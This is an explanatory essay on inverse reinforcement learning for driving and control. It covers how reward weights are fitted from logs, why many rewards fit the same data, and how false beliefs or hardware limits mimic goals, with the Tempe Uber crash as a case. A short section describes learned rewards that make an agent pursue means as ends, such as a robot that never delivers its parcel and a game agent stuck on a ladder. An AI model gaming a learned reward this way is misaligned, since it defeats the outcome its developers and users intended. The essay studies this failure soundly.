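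The multipliers in c are the cost weights, and c·f(τ) is the trajectory's cost. Each extra unit of cost divides a trajectory's probability by e, or about 2.7. The sum Z, called the **partition function**, runs over every trajectory the driver could have taken.

The analyst then looks for the weights that make the recorded trajectory τ* as probable as possible. Its log-probability is −c·f(τ*) − log Z, and the slope of this with respect to the weights is

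gradient = Σ P(τ)·f(τ) − f(τ*) = expected features − observed features

If the current weights predict more braking than the log shows, the gradient for braking is positive and the analyst raises the cost of braking. The analyst stops adjusting the weights when the expected and observed features match. Rosbach and colleagues use costs in this way, while Huang and colleagues use rewards, which reverses the gradient's sign.

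The formula also includes an assumption about how consistent the driver is. Wu and colleagues multiply the reward by a factor, β, that grows as the driver approaches perfect optimization, and they set it to 1. Doubling β has exactly the same effect as doubling every weight, so large weights may reflect strong preferences or just a very consistent driver.

### One step by hand

A driver approaching a stationary queue can either brake gently from a distance or brake late. Gentle braking has a delay of 2 and a braking effort of 1, while late braking has a delay of 1 and an effort of 3. In the log, the driver braked gently.

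The analyst starts with a weight of 1 on each feature, so gentle braking costs 3 and late braking costs 4. The probability of gentle braking is e⁻³/(e⁻³ + e⁻⁴), or 0.73. The expected delay is then 0.73 × 2 + 0.27 × 1 = 1.73, and the expected effort is 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 3 = 1.54. Subtracting the observed values of 2 and 1 gives a gradient of (−0.27, +0.54). The analyst adds this to the weights, using a step size of 1:

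| | Weight on delay | Weight on braking | Cost of gentle braking | Cost of late braking | Probability of gentle braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.73 |
| After | 0.73 | 1.54 | 3.00 | 5.35 | 0.91 |

A second step raises the probability to 0.94, but with only this one record the procedure never converges. Each step shifts weight from delay to braking, and after about 80 steps the weight on delay becomes negative. That would mean the driver enjoys being delayed, which is consistent with everything in the log.

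In practice, researchers use many records and subtract a penalty for large weights. Huang and colleagues penalize the squares of the weights, and Wu and colleagues penalize the absolute values. In the braking example, a penalty on squares would stop the weights from growing forever but still leave the weight on delay negative. The analyst needs another record in which the driver accepted some hard braking to save time.

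### Choosing the alternatives

The braking example had two possible trajectories, but a driver who chooses among ten pedal settings and ten steering angles ten times a second has 10¹⁰⁰ possible five-second trajectories. Z is a sum over all of them. Ziebart's original method avoids listing them by dividing the world into a modest number of states, but this becomes impractical when position, speed and other traffic all vary continuously. Driving studies therefore usually compare the recorded trajectory with a sample of candidates.

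Huang and colleagues generate at most 33 candidate trajectories. Each is a smooth curve that ends in the current lane or a neighbouring one, at a speed within 5 m/s of the current speed. The researchers simulate each candidate because other drivers would have reacted to it. Surrounding cars follow their recorded paths until the simulated car gets too close, then brake according to a standard car-following formula.

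Other drivers' reactions affect the recovered reward. When Huang and colleagues switched them off, the model fitted its training data slightly better and its test data slightly worse. They argue that a lane change into a modest gap appears to end in a crash if nobody behind will slow down, so the method wrongly treats a reasonable option as a terrible one.

Rosbach and colleagues, most of whom worked at Volkswagen, took the candidate paths from the planner they wanted to tune. The planner searches through combinations of acceleration and wheel angle and produces about 4,000 candidates in each planning cycle. The path the human drove is not among them, so the researchers used the candidates closest to it instead.

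The mix of candidates can change the recovered reward function even when the driver's behaviour stays the same. Suppose the list in the braking example contained ten nearly identical versions of late braking. With weights of 1 and 1, the probability of gentle braking would drop from 0.73 to 0.21, and the first adjustment to the weights would be almost three times as large. Wu and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing the range of feature values into bins and resampling so that each bin has roughly the same number of candidates. For cars driving freely, this cut the average distance between predicted and actual paths from 0.26 to 0.21 metres. In merging traffic, the distance rose slightly, from 0.067 to 0.072 metres, although the recorded trajectories became more probable.

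The way candidate paths are sampled can prevent a motive from being recovered. Wu and colleagues discard every path that would hit something before they fit the weights. This saves computing time, but no weight can then directly represent the drivers' wish to avoid collisions, because no candidate collides. Huang and colleagues keep the colliding paths and fix the collision weight at −10, which they found worked better than learning it. A log without crashes can show that drivers give collisions a large weight, but it can't show an upper limit on that weight.

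### What the studies of human drivers found

Huang and colleagues fitted a separate reward function to each of 100 drivers. Most drivers gave high weight to the risks ahead and behind, but they differed in how much they valued speed, comfort and sparing others from braking. The researchers measured accuracy by how far the closest of the three most probable candidate trajectories ended from the car's true position. This error averaged 2.07 metres with personal reward functions and 2.68 metres with a single one fitted to 20 drivers. Dropping the feature for effects on others raised these errors to 2.20 and 3.41 metres. Standard traffic formulas were off by 4.50 metres, though each produced only one trajectory.

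The advantage of personal reward functions is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers cut each driver's 50 to 70 seconds of video into 50 five-second pieces, which total 250 seconds and so must overlap heavily. They chose 35 pieces at random for training and used the other 15 for testing, so most test pieces share several seconds with a training piece. This overlap helped the shared reward function much less.

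Huang and colleagues also warn that their recovered rewards only rank candidates. It is an open question whether one would work for training a driving policy from scratch, the usual use of a reward function.

Wu and colleagues fitted one reward function to all drivers, so their result is an average over them. The recordings, from American roundabouts, covered 113 cars driving freely and 233 pairs in which one car was merging in front of or behind another. The drivers' true rewards were again unknown. The method took five or six minutes, compared with 21 to 30 hours for a nested method, and its predictions were more accurate. On road layouts not in the training data, the average error rose from 0.21 to 0.74 metres for free driving, but only from 0.066 to 0.072 metres for merging.

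The weights were less stable than the predictions. Relative to forward acceleration, the weight on jerk was 0.363 in free driving and 0.007 in merging traffic, a fifty-fold difference. Drivers may well tolerate jerkier motion when they have to fit into a gap, but the datasets came from different roundabouts and the merging model had two extra features, so it is hard to say how much of the change reflects the drivers' preferences.

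Rosbach and colleagues had the more practical aim of sparing engineers from tuning the planner by hand. They recorded a person driving a Volkswagen prototype, with object recognition switched off so that only the road mattered. They then searched for weights that would make the planner drive like the human. When learning started from random weights, it reduced the average distance between the planner's path and the human's by 73% on straight roads and 43% on curves. When it started from an engineer's hand-tuned weights, the reductions were 22% on straight roads and 4% on curves, where the engineer had evidently already done well.

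The recovered weights in this study describe the human's driving in terms of the planner's twelve features. They are useful for making the planner imitate a person, even if the person did not weigh those features. The same caution applies to all these results, since the researchers judged their reward functions mainly by how well they reproduced paths. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) uses an IRL-based driver model for its case study, partly because nobody had previously validated that type of model.

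### Rewards without readable weights

An analyst can replace the weighted sum with a neural network that takes in the raw situation and outputs a reward directly. This removes the need for a feature list, but the network has no labelled weights, such as one for headway, to inspect.

This flexibility can be a serious handicap when there is little data. Wu and colleagues compared their method with guided cost learning, the neural-network method that Finn, Levine and Abbeel tried on a PR2 robot. In free driving, guided cost learning had an average error of 3.73 metres on familiar roads and 46.7 metres on new ones. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that 80 training trajectories were probably too few.

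A much larger comparison, *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022), found almost no difference in accuracy between a weighted sum of seven features and a neural network. It used 10,564 training examples from city driving recorded by cars from Waymo, a driverless taxi company. One of the weighted sum's three top-ranked candidate trajectories matched the recorded trajectory 69.9% of the time, compared with 68.6% for the neural network, which scored the same candidates. At least on this task, an analyst could have readable weights without losing accuracy.

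The same experiment suggests that the maximum-entropy assumption was not critical. Huang and Liu's team also tried maximum-margin IRL, which looks for a reward function that separates expert trajectories from others by a margin, as the survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains. It performed almost as well as maximum-entropy IRL, while hand-tuned weights did clearly worse.

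Researchers who use a neural reward can plot it. Wen, Jian and He, in *Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors*, studied people driving behind Waymo's cars and behind ordinary ones. Their method first learns the total future reward that each action leads to, then subtracts the discounted value of the next situation to get the reward for the present moment. They drew this reward as heat maps, varying two quantities at a time and holding the others at their averages.

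According to the heat maps, calmer drivers travelling at 12 to 16 m/s preferred a gap of 22 to 28 metres behind a Waymo car, but only 14 to 20 metres behind an ordinary one. Their actual headways differed much less, averaging 2.75 seconds behind a Waymo car and 2.69 seconds behind an ordinary one across all speeds. The maps also hold the other quantities in the reward function at their averages, and Wen and colleagues point out that some of the preferences may change when those quantities vary.

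Many researchers have recently used adversarial methods, in which one network learns to distinguish recorded driving from simulated driving while another learns to produce driving that passes as real. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a review, distinguishes two versions. Generative adversarial imitation learning copies the behaviour without recovering an explicit reward function. Adversarial IRL structures the first network to extract a reward function that should still apply when the dynamics change. A more complex method doesn't always fit better. When Wen and colleagues predicted the gaps that people kept behind Waymo's cars, adversarial IRL did worse than a car-following formula with five adjustable parameters, although their own neural method did better than both.

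*Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) describes a failure of adversarial IRL, which was used to recover human drivers' incentives from recorded traffic and run realistic simulated cars. The recovered rewards were negative, and the simulated cars immediately drove off the track. If every second on the road earns −1, a car scores higher by leaving after one second (−1) than by driving for 50 seconds (−50). This fault appears once a policy can end the drive early. A method that compares only five-second pieces would never reveal it, because adding a constant to the reward makes no difference when comparing trajectories of equal length.

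*SocialTraj* (2025) reduces the reward function to a single unknown number. It uses maximum-entropy IRL to estimate a "social value orientation" for each vehicle near an automated car, an angle that represents how the driver balances their own interests against other people's. It then uses the estimate to predict where the vehicle will go. A few seconds of driving are more likely to be enough to estimate one number than seven weights, but the analyst has to fix everything else about the driver's preferences in advance.

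### The evidence from automated vehicles' own logs

Everything so far concerns human drivers, with one possible exception. Huang, Liu and colleagues fitted their weights to the track of the Waymo car itself, which they chose because it contains no aggressive or unsafe driving. They describe the data as human driving, but Waymo describes its open dataset as "an unlabeled mixture of data from both manual and autonomous driving operations". The recovered weights presumably blend the preferences of Waymo's human drivers with whatever its software was optimizing. Outsiders cannot separate the two, and there is no published reward function to compare the result with.

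The missing labels also affect the work of Wen and colleagues. They recovered the reward functions of people driving behind Waymo's cars, which give no direct information about the cars' own reward functions. A person may have been driving the "autonomous vehicle" in some of their 264 recordings of people following one. Any difference between the 264 and the other 1,376 recordings could then partly be a reaction to a car covered in sensors rather than to how its software drives.

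As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tried to infer the reward function of a deployed automated vehicle from its own trajectories. This may be because most researchers in the field want to make automated cars drive more like people, and a company can usually look up its own planner's cost function. Research on test vehicles tends to have the same practical aim. *Inverse RL Scene Dynamics Learning for Nonlinear Predictive Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), for example, uses data from the researchers' own vehicles, including a quarter-scale car, to learn reward weights for a new controller.

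The closest example to a machine's own log comes from a simulated boat in *Learning Autonomous Docking Operation of Fully Actuated Autonomous Surface Vessel* (Vijayakumar, Atmanand and Somayajula, 2024). A path-planning program chose routes into empty docks, and a simple controller steered the boat along them. The researchers trained a neural reward function on 500 of the resulting trajectories and tested it on 50 others. It produced plausible routes, usually towards the empty dock. They present the trajectories as expert data and the result as human-like docking, but no human steered the boat. Because they knew which program had planned the routes, they could have checked whether the recovered reward matched what that program was minimizing, but they only report how the routes looked.

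Rosbach and colleagues could have run the kind of test suggested earlier for robot arms, because they had a planner, weights an engineer had written for it, and a method for recovering weights from a drive. But they applied the method only to a human's driving. Testing it on the planner's own driving would still have been an easy version of the problem, because they would have known the planner's features and every candidate it considered. An outside investigator with only the log would have to guess both.

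## Why many reward functions fit the same log

Several reward functions can fit the same log, so an investigator who guessed a planner's features and candidate paths correctly might still recover the wrong one. A reward function is **identifiable** from a type of data if an unlimited amount of that data would single it out. More data of the same type reduces errors from noise and small samples, but it cannot make an unidentifiable reward function identifiable. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out, two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour produce the same logs, so no estimator that uses only the logs can distinguish them.

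### Zero rewards and changes of scale

A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any log. If nothing earns a reward, all actions are equally good, so whatever the machine did was optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) points out that no experiment on an optimal machine can rule out this function, because a machine with no rewards might happen to act exactly like one with a goal. Analysts usually exclude it by assumption. The maximum-entropy model also excludes it, because under that model a machine with no rewards would choose its actions at random, and a car that stays in its lane for an hour is clearly not doing that.

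Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the best actions unchanged, so the one-step example gave only the ratio of the two weights. Amin and Singh compare this multiplication to counting in cents instead of dollars, and remove the ambiguity by rescaling every reward function to run from 0 to 1. In a maximum-entropy model, the scale depends on how consistent the analyst assumes the machine to be.

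### Potential-based shaping

Engineers often add extra rewards for progress to help a machine learn faster, but these rewards can teach it the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a learning program for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it collected the reward each time it turned back towards the goal.

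The solution is to charge as much for retreating as for advancing. The engineer chooses a **potential function** Φ, which gives every state a number, and adds the change in potential to the original reward r:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state, and γ is the **discount factor**, a number up to 1 that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. Over three steps, the extra terms add up to

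[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. On a long trajectory, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards zero if γ is below 1, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The machine cannot change where it started, so the total reward of every trajectory from that state shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

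The machine on a line shows what this does to a recovered cost. It covered 80% of the remaining distance at each step, which is optimal for the cost 3.2·x′² + u², where x is its position, u its push and x′ = x + u its next position. Without discounting, adding the change in squared position, x′² − x² = 2xu + u², gives

3.2·x′² + 2u² + 2xu

The best push still covers 80% of the distance, even though the weight on squared effort has doubled. If the analyst's feature list includes the product xu, the rank of the recovery matrix will stay too low to determine the weights, however much data is collected. If the list contains only x′² and u², the analyst gets a single ratio of 3.2, but it is unique only because of the choice of features.

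### States the machine never visited

Suppose a car approaches a red light 1,000 times and always stops at the line, and every recording ends before the light changes. One reward function that fits this log penalizes crossing the line on red. Another rewards being stopped near the line. If both also include a small reward for making progress, they predict the same driving while the light is red. When the light turns green, a car with the first reward function drives on, and a car with the second stays where it is.

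Logs from real cars contain plenty of green lights, but they may not contain a broken traffic light or a police officer waving cars through on red.

How much a log limits the possible rewards in unvisited states depends on the planner. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that if a machine always acts optimally, its log places almost no limits on the rewards in states it never visits. The main limit is that going to those states cannot have been worthwhile, or the machine would have gone there. An analyst could therefore add a large reward to an unvisited state and still fit the log, if they also add a large enough penalty for entering it.

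### What the theorems guarantee

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that scaling and potential-based shaping never change the optimal policy. They also proved that any other change to the rewards may lead to worse behaviour unless the analyst assumes more about the environment. In Klassen's account of the first proof, shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the long-run score of every action available in state s, so the best action remains the best. Nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal. Without discounting, the proof requires that every policy eventually reaches a final state where no further rewards are possible.

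The converse covers changes that must be safe in every environment. A log usually comes from one environment, where many more changes are safe. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, 2021) worked out exactly how many changes are safe when a machine chooses better actions more often but still sometimes tries every action. They assume the analyst knows the policy, dynamics, discount factor and amount of randomness exactly.

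Even then, for any **value function**, which gives the total future reward expected from each state, exactly one reward function is consistent with both it and the observed policy. For example, 10 states and 5 actions give 50 unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy provides only 40 independent numbers. That leaves ten unknowns, one for each state.

Cao and colleagues simulated a case of this size with a known reward function and a discount factor of 0.95. They started the recovery from six random points. The recovered rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not match the true rewards.

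Their second theorem shows that at most one reward function fits, apart from an added constant, if the analyst sees the optimal behaviour for the same reward function under two discount factors, or two sufficiently different sets of dynamics. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the environments are too similar when shaping can change the reward in the same way in both. In the simulation, adding the optimal policy for a discount factor of 0.25 was enough to recover the true rewards up to a constant, with some numerical error. With real data, if the two environments were barely different enough, small errors in the estimated policy would cause large errors in the rewards.

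Skalse and colleagues compare planners. The table combines their results with the second theorem from Cao's team:

| What the analyst observes in unlimited quantity | What remains ambiguous |
|---|---|
| A machine that always takes a best action | Any change that keeps the same actions best in visited states, and almost anything elsewhere |
| A machine that makes random errors at a known rate, with better actions more likely | Shaping, the division of reward among possible next states, and rewards in states it cannot reach |
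| The same noisy machine in two sufficiently different environments | An added constant, if rewards depend only on states and actions |

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the main result for noisy machines to general state and action spaces, which include continuous quantities such as joint angles and torques.

An analyst can learn less about the reward function of a perfectly consistent controller than about that of an erratic one. In the earlier braking example, if the noise model is right, a driver who brakes gently 73% of the time must assign gentle braking a reward one unit higher than late braking. If a controller brakes gently every time, the analyst learns only that late braking has no higher reward. A reward of 1 for whatever the controller does and 0 for anything else will always explain its behavior. Many machines are closer to this case than human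 drivers are, so their logs may lack the noise that makes human preferences partly measurable.

### When the ambiguity matters

Ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same answer to the analyst's question. For example, an analyst who wants to predict the machine's behaviour in the conditions of the log does not need to know which function is correct. In new conditions, the choice can matter because the functions may lead to different predictions.

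Suppose the machine's motor weakens to half strength, so that x′ = x + 0.5u, and the machine recomputes its best action. From x = 1, the best push is now −1.16 under the original cost and −1.02 under the shaped cost, 3.2·x′² + 2u² + 2xu. The two costs were equivalent only because 2xu + u² equalled the change in squared position, and with the weaker motor it no longer does. If the analyst had left the extra term as x′² − x², both costs would still give −1.16.

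Shaping is harmless in new conditions if the reward function refers to the state the machine reaches, but it can be harmful if the analyst has used the old physics to rewrite the reward function in terms of the current state and action. A log from the old environment fits both versions equally well.

Skalse and colleagues prove a more pessimistic result for reward functions that depend on the next state. Wherever the dynamics differ between two environments, data from the first do not constrain the expected rewards in the second. For example, steering left on a dry road always takes a car to the left, so a log of dry-road driving does not constrain the reward for steering left and sliding straight ahead. An analyst can set that reward to any value without affecting the fit, and the value will determine what the recovered reward function predicts on ice. The result does not apply to rewards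 that depend only on the state and action. That restriction helps a lot, but the weak motor example shows that it does not solve the problem.

Amin and Singh make a similar distinction. They call differences in scale or an added constant "representational" because no environment could reveal them, and argue that analysts can ignore them. They call differences that another environment could reveal "experimental". The two explanations of the car at the stop line differ experimentally, since they predict different behavior at a green light.

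### Means mistaken for ends

A shaped reward function pays the machine for approaching a goal and charges it for moving away. If the recovered function contains the payment but not the charge, it treats a means as an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly this can turn out, using an example with three states. A delivery robot can illustrate it:

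| State | True reward per step | What the robot can do |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a parcel | 0 | Stay, or try to get a parcel, which succeeds with probability ε |
| Holding a parcel | −1 | Keep holding it, or move on to delivery |
| Delivering | M | Return to waiting |

Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. A robot that always tries to move on spends about 98% of its time waiting and receives an average reward of 0.97 per step. Holding a parcel has a reward of −1, but its long-run value is 97 higher than that of waiting, because a delivery is only one step away. The long-run value of delivering is 99 higher than that of waiting.

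Now suppose that the recovered reward is a mixture of 95% true reward and 5% value. If we set the reward for waiting to zero, holding a parcel earns 3.9 per step and delivering one earns almost 100. A robot that maximised this mixture would hold one parcel forever and never deliver anything, because continuing to make deliveries would earn only about 1 per step on average. Its true reward would be −1 per step, the lowest average possible. With these numbers, just over 2% value is enough to cause this.

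Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this calculation. They assume that the recovered reward is exactly a weighted average of true reward and value, apart from scale and a constant, and that the machine maximises its long-run average reward. For any fixed share of value in the mixture, however small, every policy that maximises the mixture has the worst possible true average reward if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

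The paper acknowledges that its theorem covers only the three-state example, but suggests that similar failures are likely wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and the machine can easily linger in poorly rewarded states that lead to them. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, a player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward function stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

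Dividing a control log into short pieces could cause this mixture. The paper's other theorems concern the same problem in a different kind of data, people's choices between short clips of behaviour. Suppose a driver moves into the exit lane in the last second of a five-second piece. The benefit, leaving the motorway, comes after the piece ends, so a reward function fitted to such pieces may reward being in the exit lane itself. The driving studies that compare five-second pieces have no equivalent of the extra costate in Jin's method for robot arms.

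Cao and colleagues find a related problem in maximum-entropy methods. When the outcomes of actions are partly random, many of these methods implicitly assume that the machine does not look ahead. The recovered reward then includes the expected change in value from one state to the next. Adding this term is a form of shaping, so the recovered reward still reproduces the original policy, but predictions based on it may fail when the dynamics change.

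Of these two errors, the 5% mixture is easier for an analyst to catch. A robot that maximised the mixture would hold its parcel forever, but the log shows regular deliveries, so solving the forward problem over a long enough period would expose the mistake. The same check does not expose shaping, because a shaped reward function produces exactly the logged behaviour until conditions change.

### Choosing the tests

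A green light would settle the stop-line question, and a few more tests would help to rule out other explanations:

| Test | If the car avoids crossing on red | If the car likes being stationary near a line |
|---|---|---|
| Red light and a line | Stops | Stops |
| Green light and a line | Drives on | Stops |
| A line but no traffic light | Drives on | Stops |

Amin and Singh work out how few tests are enough when the experimenter can make any action lead to any state. They assume that the machine acts optimally in every environment and that its rewards depend only on the state.

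The experimenter first offers the machine a choice between staying in one state forever and moving to another, which reveals which state has the higher reward. One experiment can test many pairs at once and halve the number of candidates for the best state. The same method finds the worst state. In each remaining state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. Adjusting the odds until the machine is indifferent gives that state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, the procedure takes about 20 experiments.

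Nobody can rearrange a road so freely, but Amin and Singh also ran a more realistic simulation in which they could only add or remove walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With a single maze, the largest error in any square's estimated reward averaged more than 5, even in the best of many attempts. They then chose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. After 25 mazes, the largest error averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random.

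An analyst may not need to identify the reward function completely. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of work on human behaviour, cites a proof that a reward recovered from observations in several environments can be guaranteed to transfer to new ones, even if some ambiguity remains. The guarantee requires the environments' dynamics to be linearly independent, which roughly means that none is a combination of the others.

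When analysts cannot run further tests, they often rely on a prior, an assumption about which reward functions are more plausible. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses priors that favour sparse (mostly zero) rewards or rewards with a simple matrix structure. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a related approach, normalisation, to pick one representative from all the rewards that produce the same policy.

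Both give the analyst a single answer without adding evidence about the machine. Sparsity would not help at the stop line, since each explanation needs only one term besides progress. An analyst might reasonably think the developers were more likely to build a car that is rewarded for obeying traffic lights than one that is rewarded for standing near lines, but a safety investigation cannot assume that the car pursues the objective its developers intended.

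### Access to the policy

An investigator who has the machine's software can run it in a simulator, restore the same state repeatedly and record each response, and try states that never appear in the log. Amin and Singh treat seeing the full policy as a separate case, more informative than seeing only trajectories. Testing in a simulator removes most of the ambiguity about unvisited states if the simulated sensor data are realistic enough for the software to respond as it would on the road.

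Even complete knowledge of the policy does not remove the ambiguity from shaping, because the counting argument of Cao and colleagues already assumes it. To reduce the ambiguity, the investigator has to change the dynamics or the discount factor, and the machine has to adapt to the change. If its software plans each move using an explicit dynamics model, the investigator can edit the model and let the software plan again. A trained neural network with fixed weights may keep applying its old rule. Its behaviour would then not be optimal for the new dynamics, so the theorems about multiple environments would not apply. The developer could retrain the network under the new dynamics, but the new policy might not have the same goals as the old one.

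Researchers who study human drivers have far less freedom to experiment. They can put a person in a driving simulator and turn the light green, but they can't erase the person's memory of the previous attempt, repeat exactly the same moment 1,000 times, or test the person in every state a car could be in.

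## False beliefs, physical limits and planning errors that look like goals

The theorems about identifiability assume that the analyst knows how the machine turns a reward into actions. But a log shows only the resulting actions, which depend on the reward, the machine's beliefs about its situation, what its hardware can do, and its **planner**, the process that turns beliefs and a reward into a command.

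In the one-step example, a push of −0.8 from a distance of 1 seemed to reveal a preference for saving effort. But a machine that is indifferent to effort (r = 0) makes the same push if its sensor reads 0.8 instead of 1, because it believes the push will take it all the way to zero. An analyst who knows the true distance would mistake the faulty sensor for a weight on effort. A weak motor or a poor planner can have the same effect:

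| The machine | Push from 1 | Push from 2 | Push from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs squared distance four times as heavily as squared effort | −0.8 | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Ignores effort, but its sensor reads 20% low | −0.8 | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Ignores effort, but its motor cannot push harder than 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Ignores effort, but its planner always stops at 80% of the best push | −0.8 | −1.6 | −0.4 |

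Varying the starting point identifies the machine with the weak motor, but the other three behave identically from every starting point. The analyst can identify the machine whose goal penalizes effort by halving each motor's strength and updating each machine's model of its motor to match. From a distance of 1, that machine now pushes −1, while the machines with the bad sensor and the bad planner push −1.6. To tell those two apart, the analyst needs a log of the sensor readings.

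### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running driving software from Uber, with a human operator who was looking down until about a second before the impact. The crash report from the US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, is unusually helpful because it sets out what the software perceived as well as how the car moved:

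| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | What the software took the woman for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | 72 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
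| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |
| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it also discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving sideways. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane.

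Suppose an analyst had only the car's speed, steering and braking, plus the woman's true path from a video. The Volvo's factory recorders held this kind of vehicle data for between 8 and 15 seconds around the impact. The analyst fits weights for speed, comfort and closeness to people, much as the driving studies do. In the log, the car holds about 72 km/h for four seconds while approaching a person, then slows at about 1.5 m/s², a sixth of what its brakes could manage. The fit would give almost no weight to avoiding people. The software had planned even that slight slowing for a right turn at the next junction, though in the log it looks like a weak reaction to the woman.

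The inference changes if the analyst replaces her true path with the software's predictions. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software predicted that nothing would be in the car's way, so even a car with an enormous weight on avoiding collisions would have carried on. The car's behavior up to that point is therefore almost no evidence about that weight. When the software detected a stationary object partly in the car's lane, it planned to steer around the object, which is some evidence that it avoided the obstacles it detected.

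The last 1.2 seconds are harder to explain, because the software now predicted a collision and still did not brake for it. Uber had defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. If the danger remained after that second, the software braked only if it could avoid the collision within those two limits. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake just to soften an impact.

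An analyst who had the perceived scene but not these rules would probably still conclude that the car gave little weight to avoiding a cyclist. The rules suggest a different explanation. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres, and it relied on the operator to handle real emergencies.

The braking limits mattered as well as the delay. With jerk limited to 5 m/s³, a car needs 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s², which was longer than the time left. Tempe police estimated that the car could brake harder than that, averaging 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking system, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. In the simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit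 her at under 16 km/h in the other three.

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a test that comes closer to separating beliefs from goals. Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a version of its software from six months later, which kept an object's history when its classification changed and no longer delayed braking. Uber reported that the new version would have recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. But Uber had changed many things at once, so the result does not show how much of the crash was due to false beliefs. To find out, an investigator would need to give the old planner the woman's true path. If the planner then braked in time, the problem was its false beliefs about where she was going.

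### Limits that look like costs

Uber's 7 m/s² cap on braking would also distort a reward function fitted to ordinary driving. Because the car never brakes harder than that, its reward function would appear to include a very large penalty for harder braking, when the software just doesn't permit it.

*Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task* demonstrates this error on a simulated pendulum with a known cost function. The motor could deliver at most 5 newton-metres of torque, and the controller used all of it for roughly the first second. A method that ignored the limit recovered the wrong cost weights from recordings that began during this period, and nearly the right ones from recordings that began later.

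The paper's method treats the largest torque in the recording as a possible limit and computes its KKT multiplier, which measures how strongly the limit acts on the motion. In the early recordings the multiplier was positive, so the largest torque, 5 newton-metres, was a real limit. In the later ones it was zero, so the controller would not have used more torque even if it had been available. The method recovered the cost weights correctly in both cases. It did not detect the limit in the opposite direction because the motor never pushed hard enough that way to reach it.

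A multiplier can show that something stopped the machine from pushing harder, but not whether it was a hard limit or a steep penalty. For example, if the machine on a line ignores effort, has a motor limit of 0.8 and starts from 1, it ends up 0.2 from its target. Pushing slightly harder would then reduce its squared distance at a rate of 0.4 per unit of push. A machine with an unlimited motor would therefore also push exactly 0.8 if its objective included a penalty of 0.4 or more for each unit beyond that. If the machines start from 2, pushing beyond 0.8 reduces the squared distance faster. The machine with the weak motor still pushes 0.8, but one with a penalty of 1 per unit pushes 1.5. A machine with a penalty of 3 per unit would still push 0.8, as if it had a hard limit. We can only use the log to rule out penalties too small to have held the machine back in the situations recorded.

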